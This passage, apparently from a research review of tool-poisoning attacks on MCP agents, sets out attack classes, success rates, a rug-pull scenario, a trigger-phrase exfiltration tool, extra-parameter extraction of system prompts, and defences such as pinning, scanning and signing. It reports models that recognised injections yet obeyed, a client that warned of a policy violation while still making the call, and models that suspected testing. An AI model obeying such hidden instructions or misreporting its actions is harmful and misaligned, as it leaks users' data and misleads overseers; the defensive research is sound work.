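The rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 are more suspicious. Both models had exactly the same rate in all nine of the similar set-ups, while most others varied by several points. This could be because the two models rarely managed to call tools. An agent that can't use its tools is safe from tool poisoning, so without a test of ordinary tasks, there is no way to tell whether these models resisted the attack or just couldn't carry it out.

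### Which attacks worked

Parameter binding, an attack on the values that the model writes into a call, had the highest success rate of any class, 51.9%. In smolagents, it worked in 13 of 17 runs. Shaikh and Montaruli's broad tool poisoning class, which covers malicious instructions in the description field, had a lower success rate (27.2%) but accounts for 1,460 of the 2,113 successes because it includes 26 of the 45 scenarios.

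| Attack class | ASR | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding | 51.9% | 208 |
| Instructions in the description | 27.2% | 5,359 |
| Confused deputy (a trusted tool misused for the attacker) | 25.7% | 627 |
| Instructions in annotations | 24.3% | 206 |
| Payload hidden in a long text | 24.2% | 207 |
| Poisoned memory | 11.5% | 1,025 |
| False claims of authority at protocol level | 3.3% | 210 |

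One scenario can produce at most 216 verdicts, from 18 models in 12 set-ups, so a class with 208 verdicts in the last column consists of a single scenario. This is true of 11 of the study's 14 classes. The 51.9% is therefore the success rate of one attack text, and a differently worded attack of the same kind might do much better or worse.

The average for a large class can also obscure high success rates within it. Within the description class, attacks that combined a language other than English with a claim that the action was mandatory for compliance succeeded in 66.0% of runs, a higher rate than for parameter binding. The researchers take this as a sign that safety training is weaker outside English. But these attacks changed both the language and the justification, so the compliance claim may explain part of their success.

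### The earlier picture from *MCPTox*

*MCPTox*, a 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, gives some support to the result for parameter binding. Attacks that tampered with a parameter succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for the two patterns that made the agent call a different tool.

Wang and colleagues took 353 tools from 45 live MCP servers. For each server, they gave language models examples of the three patterns and had them write pairs of a harmless user request and a poisoned tool. They then checked by hand that one of the server's legitimate tools could carry out the attack. To test a model, they put the poisoned tool and the server's legitimate tools in its system prompt, gave it the request and recorded the tool calls it wrote.

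MCPTox tested 16 models, four of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 20 settings. The mean attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still rarely. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction.

The number of test cases is unclear. The text gives 1,348, but the counts for the three patterns in the paper's table are 224, 548 and 725, which add up to 1,497. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The larger number may include cases they later threw out, but that is a guess. The discrepancy is unlikely to change the overall findings, but it makes the exact percentages harder to check.

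The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also show that an average can mislead an attacker or a defender. The "important" tag slightly raised attack success on average, but on this model it cut the success rate of parameter tampering from 47.7% to 6.4%, probably because it made the attack easier to recognise.

### Why 36.5% and 22.9% aren't comparable

The mean fell from 36.5% to 22.9% between the two studies, but this doesn't show that agents became safer, because the studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues counted the calls a model intended to make, while Shaikh and Montaruli required that the agent dispatch a call or that a request arrive. The studies also used different models and attack texts.

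The two groups score calls to the poisoned tool in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a legitimate tool performed the malicious action. They recorded a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure because it isn't stealthy, and such calls made up 18.9% of their failures. In the later study, calls to the malicious server's own tools count as successes and make up about half of them. The later scoring is closer to what a user should care about, since calling the attacker's tool sends the arguments to the attacker, as happened with the addition tool in 2025.

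DeepSeek-R1 followed the attack in 70.9% of cases in the first study and 3.6% in the second. This difference is not evidence that R1 improved, because both studies tested nominally the same model.

### Results from desktop applications

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, four finished products that let a model work on the user's own computer. They ran each with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, except Claude Desktop, which supported only the Claude model. They tried each attack five times per combination of product and model, enough to show that an attack can work but too few to estimate its success rate precisely.

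Each poisoned description was designed to make the agent misuse the application's built-in tools, such as its file reader; reveal the system prompt, tool list and conversation; or misuse a tool from another server. The table shows the range of success rates across applications.

| Model | Built-in tools | Prompt and conversation | Another server's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20–80% | 0–100% | 0–60% |
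| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 20–80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 80–100% |

With GPT-4o, the attack targeting the prompt and conversation failed all five times in Cursor and worked all five times in Cline. Even with so few runs, that is unlikely to be chance, so something in the application made a difference, perhaps its system prompt. GPT-4o followed fewer attacks overall than the other models, but often because it ignored the text or failed to act on it. Shaikh and Montaruli say other researchers reported a success rate near 100% for the same model on a different set of 32 scenarios.

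Attacks through a false error message, which the tool returned after a call, mostly worked at least as well as attacks through descriptions. Li and Gao also redirected email by shadowing, which succeeded in most combinations. Every application except Cline collapsed the details of a call by default, so the user saw only that the email had been sent.

Some failures came from the applications rather than the model. If two servers offered a tool with the same name, Cursor always called the one listed first in its configuration file, even when the model had chosen the other. An attacker whose server was listed first could therefore receive arguments intended for a trusted server. None of the four applications checked whether a tool still existed before calling it.

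### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often easier to attack, because tool poisoning exploits their skill at following instructions. *Weighing the Envelope* (November 2026), a paper on defences for single agents, repeats the claim without qualification.

The original evidence comes mainly from Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba that comes in several sizes and can reason step by step before answering or skip that stage:

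| Qwen3 model | ASR without reasoning | ASR with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made every model more vulnerable, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Vulnerability did not rise steadily with size. Wang and colleagues compare the 32B model with the 8B model, but the 14B model was less vulnerable than the 8B, and the 235B less than the 32B. The 235B model uses only 22 billion of its parameters at a time, so its place in the size order is debatable, but that does not affect the 14B result.

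The comparison between model families is weaker still. Wang and colleagues describe o1-mini and Phi-4 as powerful and cite their rates of over 70%. Both were small even for their time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was generally stronger than Phi-4, had a rate of 34.3%.

The claim is probably partly true at the bottom of the range. To carry out a poisoned instruction, a model has to detect it, retain it until the trigger occurs and write an extra call correctly. GPT-3.5-turbo's rate of 14.9% may reflect failures at those steps more than refusals. A benchmark that counts only successful attacks gives the same score to a model that misses an instruction and one that refuses it.

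The claim does not hold as a general rule in the 2026 results, though. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, the three newer Claude models all had rates below 2%, while the two older ones had rates above 12%. Claude Fable 5, which had the lowest rate of all, was also among the most capable models tested. By contrast, Mistral's Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor, Large 2, and more vulnerable than the much smaller Ministral 3.

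Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the difference to how much each company invests in safety training. This fits the pattern, but they had no measure of investment, and they acknowledge that differences in how models process text could contribute. They still expect that better instruction following may make models more susceptible. These ideas can both be right. A more capable model is better able to carry out an attack, but also better able to recognise one if its developer has trained it to, so capability alone doesn't determine whether a model follows a poisoned description.

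### Models that recognised the attack and complied

Gemini 2.5 Pro has behaved much as Claude Sonnet 5 did in the four runs where it called the text a prompt injection and then obeyed it. Li and Gao read the reasoning that the applications displayed and found that Gemini could identify the abnormal instructions but followed them anyway, writing that it was preferable to proceed despite the anomalies.

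Claude Desktop sometimes blocked a malicious call and displayed a message that the request appeared to violate its usage policy. In other cases it displayed the same message but still made the call.

In these cases, a reviewer who saw only the agent's warning would score the run as a successful defence, even though the data had leaked. As a simple precaution, a host could stop whenever the model reports an injection, which would have prevented four of Sonnet 5's ten failures. This would do little for the weakest models, because Amazon Nova Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 complied and gave no sign of detecting a problem.

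### What a low rate means over many exposures

Even a low success rate per exposure can lead to a high overall risk, because an agent may encounter poisoned descriptions many times and an attacker can reach many agents. If each exposure succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Claude Opus 4.8's rate of 1.5%, the chance over 200 exposures is 1 − 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 95%. At Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.4%, it is about 55%.

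The assumption of independence is doubtful because the same model usually reacts to the same text in the same way, as the 93.5% agreement between the two full runs indicates. If one description in 67 always fooled a model and the others never did, the average rate would be 1.5%. An attacker who picked a description at random and repeated it 200 times would have only a 1.5% chance of ever succeeding, but one who first tested them all on a private copy of the agent would succeed on the first real attempt.

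Results from another kind of test fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, which attacked models through content that agents read during a task. Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.6% of cases on the first attempt and 6.5% within 15 attempts. Repetition therefore helped the attacker a lot, though somewhat less than if the attempts had been independent, which would have given a failure rate of about 8.6%.

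It is much less certain how often a user should expect to encounter a poisoned description. Li and Gao scanned servers from four public registries in mid-2025 and found 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions, out of tens of thousands of listings. A typical user may never have connected one of these servers. But a single poisoned server can reach many people if it becomes popular, and the scan could detect only the kinds of text it was designed to find.

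### Fixed attacks and newer models

Shaikh and Montaruli used fixed, published attacks, so the low rates they found may partly reflect the models' familiarity with those attacks. Gray Swan refreshes its attacks, so its tests give an idea of how large this effect is. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 failed within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Claude Fable 5's rate on the same set was 2.8%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. By September, the set had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the two models' rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. The September tests also let some requests fall back to an older Claude model, but Anthropic found that this did not reduce robustness, so the newer attacks are the likelier reason both rates more than doubled.

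Anthropic also leaves out models that were used in the competitions from which Gray Swan collects its attacks. Participants tailor their attacks to those models, so they tend to do worse than models nobody had targeted. For tool descriptions specifically, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Subverting Tool Arguments* that text revised based on a model's responses succeeded more often than fixed templates. Their targets included the recent models GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B.

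Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, did best on the refreshed Gray Swan set, with an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. These rates are for attacks in material such as emails, and Wang and colleagues' experiment with borrowed attack texts suggests that they may not apply to tool definitions.

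The July tests of tool poisoning came too early to include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dates from September, or Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Repeating the tests on the newest models may also be difficult, because the models may suspect that they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Such a model could well notice a clue in Shaikh and Montaruli's set-up, where the attacker's web address pointed to the same machine that the agent was running on.

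## Checking descriptions before the model relies on them

A host receives every tool definition before the model does, so it can check the text first instead of relying on the model to resist an attack. Most hosts do little of this checking. When Huang and colleagues compared seven MCP clients in March 2026, five had no static validation, meaning they passed definitions to the model without examining the text.

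### Reading the whole definition

The simplest check is to show a person the tool's definition and let them compare it with what they expect the tool to do. Adding two numbers doesn't require a private key, so a user who read the addition tool's full description would probably have refused it.

Checking a tool's name and short summary isn't enough, because an attacker can keep both harmless and put the instructions in the longer description. According to Huang and colleagues, Cline and Anthropic's command-line client display descriptions on a configuration page during setup, but once work begins the user mostly sees individual calls. By then the description may already have taken effect. Trail of Bits therefore tells users to review all descriptions carefully before they allow them. Even a screen that looks complete may omit something. Rashidi (2026) points out in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment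 of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that nothing in MCP requires the text shown for approval to match the text the model reads.

The amount of reading is also a problem. To test scanning software, Shaikh and Montaruli collected 125 descriptions from ten ordinary MCP servers, not counting the text attached to each parameter. Few people will read that much before trying a new tool. Huang and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without looking at them, and a longer dialog may well make it worse.

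Reading tool descriptions works better in a company, where one qualified person can do it for everyone. The reviewer may also know why the company installed a tool, which can settle whether an odd instruction is legitimate.

### Rug pulls and pinning

A review covers only the definition as it stood that day, and a rug pull exploits this by changing the tool after approval. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) applies the term to malicious changes in what an approved tool does, what data it accesses or what permissions it needs. The change can be in the definition, the program behind it, or both.

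In June 2026 Microsoft published a scenario in which only the definition changes. A finance team has built an agent that helps analysts with supplier invoices. The agent can query the company's list of approved suppliers, read and send email, and call an outside server that checks bank details. The team's service owner approved the outside server, but nobody did a separate security review. The attack has four phases:

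1. A developer of the outside server publishes an update. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description now contains hidden instructions. They tell the agent to fetch the last 30 unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to its next call as an extra parameter, supposedly to help detect fraud.
2. The agent's platform picks up the new description automatically. Since a changed description doesn't trigger a new approval in this configuration, the instructions take effect at once.
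3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoice data, which it may do because it has the analyst's permissions, and sends the summary along with the bank details.
4. The server returns a plausible confirmation and passes the summary to the attacker. The analyst sees a normal answer.

Microsoft says attackers used techniques of this kind against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it doesn't name any victims. The scenario illustrates how an attack could work but doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

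Pinning would interrupt the attack in the second phase. When someone approves a tool, the host computes and stores a hash of its definition, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the definition does. The host computes the hash again each time the server lists its tools. If the two hashes differ, the host withholds the new definition from the model until someone approves it. MCP doesn't require pinning. As Rashidi notes, the protocol's change notice only indicates that a client's copy of the list is out of date.

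Shaikh and Montaruli recommend pinning each tool by hashing its description and schema. Their results suggest that hashing the entire definition would be safer, because attacks through annotations worked nearly as often as attacks through descriptions. The hash also has to outlast the session. All the frameworks they tested request the tool list at most once per session, so a host has no second listing to compare within a session. None of the frameworks compares listings, but a separate program can. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes one that hashes installed tools and reports changes.

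Pinning compares a definition only with its own earlier version, so it accepts a tool that was poisoned from the start, as the addition tool was. It also misses changes to a tool's code that leave the definition, and therefore the hash, unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool that at first only downloads pictures, but weeks later also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. Pinning would miss this change if the definition stayed the same, and it would have missed the extra line of code in `postmark-mcp` for the same reason.

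Honest authors also change their descriptions, and even fixing a typo triggers a new request for approval. Showing only the changed words would make these requests quick to judge. Microsoft advises companies to review a changed description as strictly as a change to the agent's system prompt. This is sensible because both have much the same effect on the model, but someone has to spend time reviewing every update.

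### Scanning for suspicious text

Software can check descriptions faster than people can. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that a framework could run whenever a tool is added. It flags encoded text, descriptions of more than 500 characters, and commands followed by a tool name or a web address. They ran it on the 95 descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 benign ones from servers such as GitHub's and the MCP project's own examples. They counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions.

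| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Benign descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Length | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of these | 20 of 45 | 9 of 125 |

The search for instruction patterns found everything the scanner caught. The check for encoded text recognised two common encodings, but the attacks used a different one. The length check caught only scenarios the scanner had already rejected.

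Six of the nine false alarms were the harmless references to sibling tools mentioned earlier. A host knows which server supplied each tool, so it could avoid these by ignoring references between tools from the same server. That would leave three false alarms in 125. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test this change, and it would miss some attacks, since a malicious server can offer two tools and use the description of one to direct data to the other.

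Some of the 25 scenarios that the scanner missed put their instructions outside the description, such as in a tool's result. Others phrased them as company policy, wrote them in another language or built them around a file path. The scanner missed some of the most successful attacks, namely the one on parameter binding and at least one in another language. The share of scenarios it caught may therefore overstate how much harm it would prevent.

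Because poisoned tools are rare, most flags will be false. Suppose a company uses 100 tools and one of them is poisoned. The scanner flags 7.2% of the 99 harmless tools, or about seven, and has a 44% chance of flagging the poisoned one. On average, it raises about 7.6 flags, of which 0.44, or roughly 6%, are real. If only one tool in 1,000 were poisoned, less than 1% of flags would be real. Li and Gao's scan of public registries suggests that poisoned tools are even rarer than that.

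A reviewer can read eight descriptions in a few minutes, so a company can tolerate the false flags. An ordinary user who sees seven groundless warnings will probably ignore the eighth. The missed attacks are a more serious problem. In the example, a tool that passes the scan still has a 0.6% chance of being poisoned, compared with 1% before the scan. The scanner is also public, so an attacker can reword a description until it passes.

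A scanner that uses a language model could classify descriptions by meaning rather than by pattern, and might work better in other languages. Microsoft recommends its own product of this type, Prompt Shields, for both tool descriptions and tool results. Shaikh and Montaruli's figures don't apply to such products. But the model also has to process the attacker's text, and can misclassify it.

No scanner can tell from a description alone whether the description is true. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two servers that look up programming documentation. One server's description claims the freshest and highest-quality results, and includes an instruction to use that server for any task involving code. The model may then choose it even when the user has asked for the other one. Praise without an instruction isn't tool poisoning in the strict sense, but it can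 still affect which tool the model chooses.

### Replacing the author's text

A host that replaces the tool author's description with a model's summary gains little if the model has to read the original description. TRUSTDESC has its model read the tool's code instead.

The system first finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, then collects the code this function can reach. It deletes comments, shortens the names of functions and variables to 20 characters and filters out words of praise, because an attacker could put misleading text in any of these places. A model then describes what the remaining code does. Finally, an agent tests the claims in the description, and the system removes those that prove false. In one draft, the model wrote that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to formulas. The test failed with an error, so the system corrected the description.

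Ye and colleagues tested this on 52 tools from 12 servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the generated ones. Half of the tasks were based on the generated descriptions, which may have favoured them a little. Still, replacing descriptions is unlikely to make tools much less useful, partly because honest descriptions are often poor. Of the 52 tools, 19 had only minimal descriptions, and seven had no explanation of their arguments. Generating a new description with Gemini 3 Flash took about 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents.

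The evidence on security is weaker. The researchers collected seven published attacks and found none of the malicious or misleading wording in the new descriptions. They checked this by reading the descriptions, without running an agent on them. The result was expected, since the system never uses the original text.

They also had a model act as an attacker, renaming functions and variables to make a tool look better than an identical competitor. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The rate showed no upward trend, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness. But a real attacker would keep the version from the best round. With only 12 tools in the test, chance may explain part of the 67.4% result.

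The larger limitation is that the method needs the source code. The researchers first drew 20 servers at random but had to drop eight that were remote or required a paid account. Remote servers are also where poisoned descriptions are most useful to an attacker.

TRUSTDESC also assumes that a tool's code isn't malicious. Ye and colleagues argue that attackers rarely hide malicious code in tools, probably because malware scanners are good at finding it. But the two best-known real cases, `postmark-mcp` and the SANDWORM_MODE worm, both relied on malicious code. The method is most useful to someone who maintains a collection of open-source tools and already checks their code.

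### Signed definitions

Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which leaves the tool's description unchanged and adds proof of who wrote it. The provider uses a private key to sign the whole definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key before it shows the tool to the user or the model. A new version requires a new approval. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, the client logs possible tampering and asks for approval again.

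A signature lets the client recognise impostors, which a hash can't do. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a malicious document scanner that copies the name, description and claimed maker of a well-known one. Without signatures, a user who sees both can't tell them apart. This is a realistic worry, since copied tool names caused problems for several frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean this kind of impersonation, so their claim that ETDI prevents it doesn't cover instructions hidden in a description. A signature shows who wrote the text and that nobody has altered it since, but the author of a poisoned description can sign it too. In Microsoft's finance scenario, the developer who published the update would presumably have had the provider's key, so the signature would have been valid. The only protection would have been the request for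 a new approval, which plain pinning also provides.

ETDI also needs providers and clients to adopt it together, and somebody has to manage the keys and decide whose to trust. The ETDI paper supports the design with a prototype and a security analysis rather than measured attacks. More than a year later, Trail of Bits lists it as a proposed extension to MCP. The protocol's Security Interest Group continues to work on the general problem. According to the Model Context Protocol, the group's remit includes server identity and signed assertions.

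### Watching the model's attention

If a poisoned description gets past all of these checks, it may still leave traces inside the model. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for them in the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how strongly each earlier part of the context affects the next word. In a normal call, most of the attention goes to the user's request and the description of the tool being called. The user's request receives less when a poisoned description has caused the call, and a tool the agent isn't calling receives unusually high attention.

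MindGuard calculates how much each tool influenced a call and raises an alarm if an uninvolved tool's share of the influence exceeds a threshold. It inspects the call before the host carries it out, so it can stop data from leaking. It can also identify the tool responsible even if the agent never called that tool, in which case a log of calls wouldn't show it.

The researchers tested MindGuard on small open models such as Qwen3-8B, using poisoned descriptions from *MCPTox*. With a strict threshold, it caught 91.2% of the poisoned calls on Qwen3-8B. It raised false alarms on 0.9% of the normal calls made with a poisoned tool present, and on none of those made without one. Across models, MindGuard identified the right tool in 95% to 100% of the attacks it detected, and it added less than a second per call.

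These figures are much better than the simple scanner's, but they cover a narrower task. Wang and colleagues assume the host won't carry out a direct call to the poisoned tool, and leave such calls out of the evaluation. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, about half the successful attacks were calls to the malicious server's own tools. MindGuard might still catch an earlier step, such as reading a private key through a trusted file tool. An honest description that refers to another tool could also produce the suspicious pattern, as it did with the scanner.

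The method requires access to the model's internals. A company running an open model and the provider of a closed one both have this access, but a developer who uses a model over the internet doesn't. The researchers call their argument against evasion a heuristic, not a proof, because attention is only loosely related to what causes a model's output. An attacker might find wording that changes the tool call without drawing much of the model's attention.

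### Tools that come with a web page

Checks at installation are hard to apply to WebMCP because the user installs nothing and a page can register its tools again on every visit. WebMCP is still in a public trial and may change, according to Google (2026), whose Chrome browser supports it.

Google (2026) warns agent developers about hidden instructions in tool names, parameters and descriptions, and states that no one can guarantee safety inside the model itself. It recommends scanning descriptions before any tool runs, limiting the agent to websites the task requires, and asking the user to confirm actions. The limit on websites is the firmest of these measures because ordinary code can enforce it. It helps less against the attack that Lee and colleagues tested, in which a third-party script registered the malicious tool. Such a script runs as part of the page that loads it, so the browser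 treats its tool as the site's own.

Like other uses of read-only hints, the advice on confirmation relies on the site being truthful, since an agent may skip confirmation if the site's own description or hint clearly states that the tool changes nothing.

Google also suggests marking or encoding outside text and telling the model to treat it purely as data. This suits tool results better than tool descriptions, because descriptions have to guide how the model uses the tool.

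Google's separate guidance for WebMCP tool developers (2026) recommends at most 500 characters for a tool's description, 150 for a parameter's description and 30 for a name. Short texts are easier to review, but a 500-character limit wouldn't stop many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner used the same limit, and only 2 of the 45 scenarios exceeded it. The guidance also recommends labels for tools that return outside content and for tools with serious consequences, such as transferring money. These labels help agents handle honest developers' tools properly, but they don't protect against a developer who lies.

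### Who is responsible for checking

The four organisations that rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's five reports place the responsibility differently, and there is a reasonable case for each position.

The maintainers of MCP's software development kit (SDK), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers, received one report about rug pulls. They answered that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right about the notification, since a malicious server can omit it. Reviewing calls is also sound in principle, because stolen data has to leave through some call. In practice, though, the description has already misled the model by then, and the user has to notice one wrong value in a dialog that may not show it.

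The maintainers can also point out, as the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* does, that a malicious local server already runs code on the user's machine. Remote servers don't have that access.

LangChain received two reports. It replied to the first that its library should pass on information exactly as the MCP server provides it, and isn't the place for validation. That is reasonable, because a library that silently blocked 7% of honest descriptions would break many applications, and the library has no information about which servers a developer trusts. It could still offer pinning as an option, since pinning requires no judgement about wording.

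The second report was that LangChain doesn't check arguments against the schema of any MCP tool. LangChain said this works as intended. Its case is weaker here, because a schema check is mechanical and raises few false alarms, though it wouldn't stop most leaks.

In its reply, Microsoft relied on AutoGen's documented assumption that MCP servers are trusted. Every system has to trust something, and documenting the assumption lets developers plan around it. But a server can change after a team has trusted it for good reasons, as happens in Microsoft's own finance scenario. Microsoft advises its customers to treat every changed description as a change to the system prompt, which is considerably stricter than its reply.

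deepset, which had compared MCP servers to any other outside service that users have to vet, promised to make this clearer in its documentation. The comparison holds for the choice of supplier. It breaks down on what the supplier can do, because an ordinary weather service can return a wrong forecast but can't change the recipient of an email that another program sends. A poisoned description can.

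Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that there is an "accountability vacuum", in which model providers and the developers of the specification, the SDK and the frameworks each leave the problem to someone else. The only deliberate protection they found was the model's own resistance to injection, and they add that no model provider guarantees this by contract. Their conclusion is fair for the frameworks they tested.

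Shaikh and Montaruli's claim that nobody owns the problem goes further than their evidence. The SDK maintainers said the host was responsible, and the host is best placed to act. It has access to the definition, the user's approval and the tools from other servers, and it can withhold a changed definition from the model. Shaikh and Montaruli sent no report about a finished host such as Cursor or Claude Desktop, so they don't know how its maker would have responded. Huang and colleagues found that two of the seven clients they compared validated definitions in some form, which gives a partial answer.

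## Argument leakage: data that is requested and data that is volunteered

An agent can leak data through a tool whose definition is honest, so checking tool descriptions won't prevent every leak. Suppose a user asks for the weather near their oncologist's office next Thursday. The weather service needs only a city and a date, but the agent may send it the name and street address of a cancer centre, which reveals the user's likely illness. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), which gives this example, studies how much unnecessary personal data agents put in their tool calls.

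Argument leakage means passing data to a tool when neither the task nor the data owner's rules justify giving it to that recipient. Whether a value has leaked therefore depends on who runs the tool, what the user asked for and what the data owner allows.

The data's owner isn't always the user. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a customer list to an outside translation service. The task needs the list, but if the company forbids giving customer data to outsiders, the call is still a leak, because the employee had no right to set that task. The owner's rules can also allow sharing more data than the task needs, as when a company requires a logging tool to receive every outgoing report.

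Researchers have several names for the same basic requirement. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, call it purpose-bound privacy, and Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, call it minimum-necessary disclosure. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, give a formal version:

over-exposed = (sent − (necessary ∪ intended)) ∩ retrieved

Over-exposed data is data that an agent looked up and then sent, even though the task didn't require it and the user didn't mean to share it. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to read a transaction record and email the payment date and amount to an auditor. The agent also sends the card number and security code, which are over-exposed.

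This formula doesn't account for an owner other than the user, so the customer list would count as intended. It also depends heavily on what counts as necessary. That has to be judged against the user's task, because if the tool's schema decided it, an attacker could make any value necessary by marking its parameter as required.

An agent can put data in an argument because a hidden instruction told it to or because a parameter requested the data, or it can volunteer the data with no attacker present. Invariant Labs' addition tool combined a hidden instruction with an extra parameter, but either can cause a leak alone.

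### A description that waits for a phrase

In April 2025, Trail of Bits published a tool that posed as a spellchecker and compliance checker. Its description instructed the model to call the tool as soon as the words "thank you" appeared anywhere in the conversation. The model was then to pass on every earlier message, including the output of other tools, supposedly for an internal audit. If a user thanked the assistant after an hour of normal chat, the entire conversation could be sent to the attacker in one argument.

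Trail of Bits argues that a careful attacker would rather steal the conversation than take over the user's computer. Running commands attracts attention, and the host may be in an isolated container with little worth stealing. The conversation is available either way. People often paste access keys and database passwords into a chat when they need help with software, and some MCP servers prompt them to enter credentials there. A tool that stays installed could collect them for weeks.

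The demonstration did not include a success rate. The published description was also long and full of capitalised demands, so anyone who read it would have been suspicious, and it would have exceeded the 500-character limit in Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner. A shorter version might attract less notice. The attack also requires the model to obey an instruction unrelated to the user's request, which the newest models often refuse to do.

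### Parameters that ask for data

The AI security company HiddenLayer obtained much of the same data in May 2025 with almost no text. Pearcy (2025), in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, took an addition tool with an honest one-line description and added a parameter that addition doesn't need. The parameter had no instructions, only a name, as in one of Kosman's tests. Pearcy connected the tool to Claude Desktop, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked for sums. The model filled in the extra parameter according to its name:

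| Subject of the parameter's name | What the model wrote into it |
|---|---|
| Available tools | The names of the tools on all connected servers |
| Tool call history | Earlier calls to the addition tool |
| Every input and output of every tool | Arguments and results from the session, including those of other servers |
| Model name | The exact version of the model |
| Conversation history | The conversation up to that point |
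| Chain of thought | The model's reasoning |
| System prompt | The entire system prompt |

A model's name is of little use to an attacker, but the inputs and outputs of other tools can include anything the agent has read, such as a configuration file containing a password. Leaking them also breaks the separation between servers that MCP's designers intended.

Models can invent such contents, so Pearcy looked for ways to check them. The reasoning in the argument closely matched the reasoning Claude displayed to the user, and the system prompt resembled copies that other people had published. However, the results varied from run to run, and he didn't count successes.

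A list of the available tools can also help an attacker write a hidden instruction. Once Pearcy knew which tools were connected, he changed the addition tool's description so that the model would write a file if the user refused the addition. The user refused, and the agent wrote the file through another server's tool without asking for consent.

Pearcy's main advice to client developers was to block tools that have unused parameters. This would catch the basic demonstration, but a host can't see the code of a remote server. Code that forwards a stolen value also uses the parameter, as in Pearcy's own example of sending the data to an outside address.

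Two weeks later, HiddenLayer tried the idea outside MCP. In *Beyond MCP*, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025) set up a banking assistant with one real function, which checked a balance. They then typed the definition of a fake function into the user's message and told the model to call it. One of its parameters was for the system prompt, and GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 all filled it in. GPT-4o only wrote out the call as text, while the other three also tried to make it. The method also extracted the built-in system prompts of Cursor and the Claude and ChatGPT desktop applications, using models including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and o4-mini.

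This follow-up shows that the behaviour isn't specific to MCP, but the leak is of a different kind. The user supplied the definition, the exposed text belonged to the application's developer, and no tool operator received anything. The fake function for the banking assistant also had a description telling the model what to put in the parameter, so the test didn't isolate the effect of the name.

The distinction between a hidden instruction and a request for data is often blurred in practice. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that agent frameworks pass parameter descriptions to the model word for word. The model therefore has these descriptions in its context when it writes the arguments. An attacker can give a parameter a neutral name and use its description to request the data, so the description is both.

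HiddenLayer's experiments are dated, since all the models are from 2025 or earlier. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a larger test, *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, in October 2025. They added unnecessary parameters to ordinary tools and tried them on ten models. This attack succeeded in 76.5% of cases on average, the highest rate of the 12 attack types in the benchmark. Instructions hidden in tool descriptions succeeded in 20.2%.

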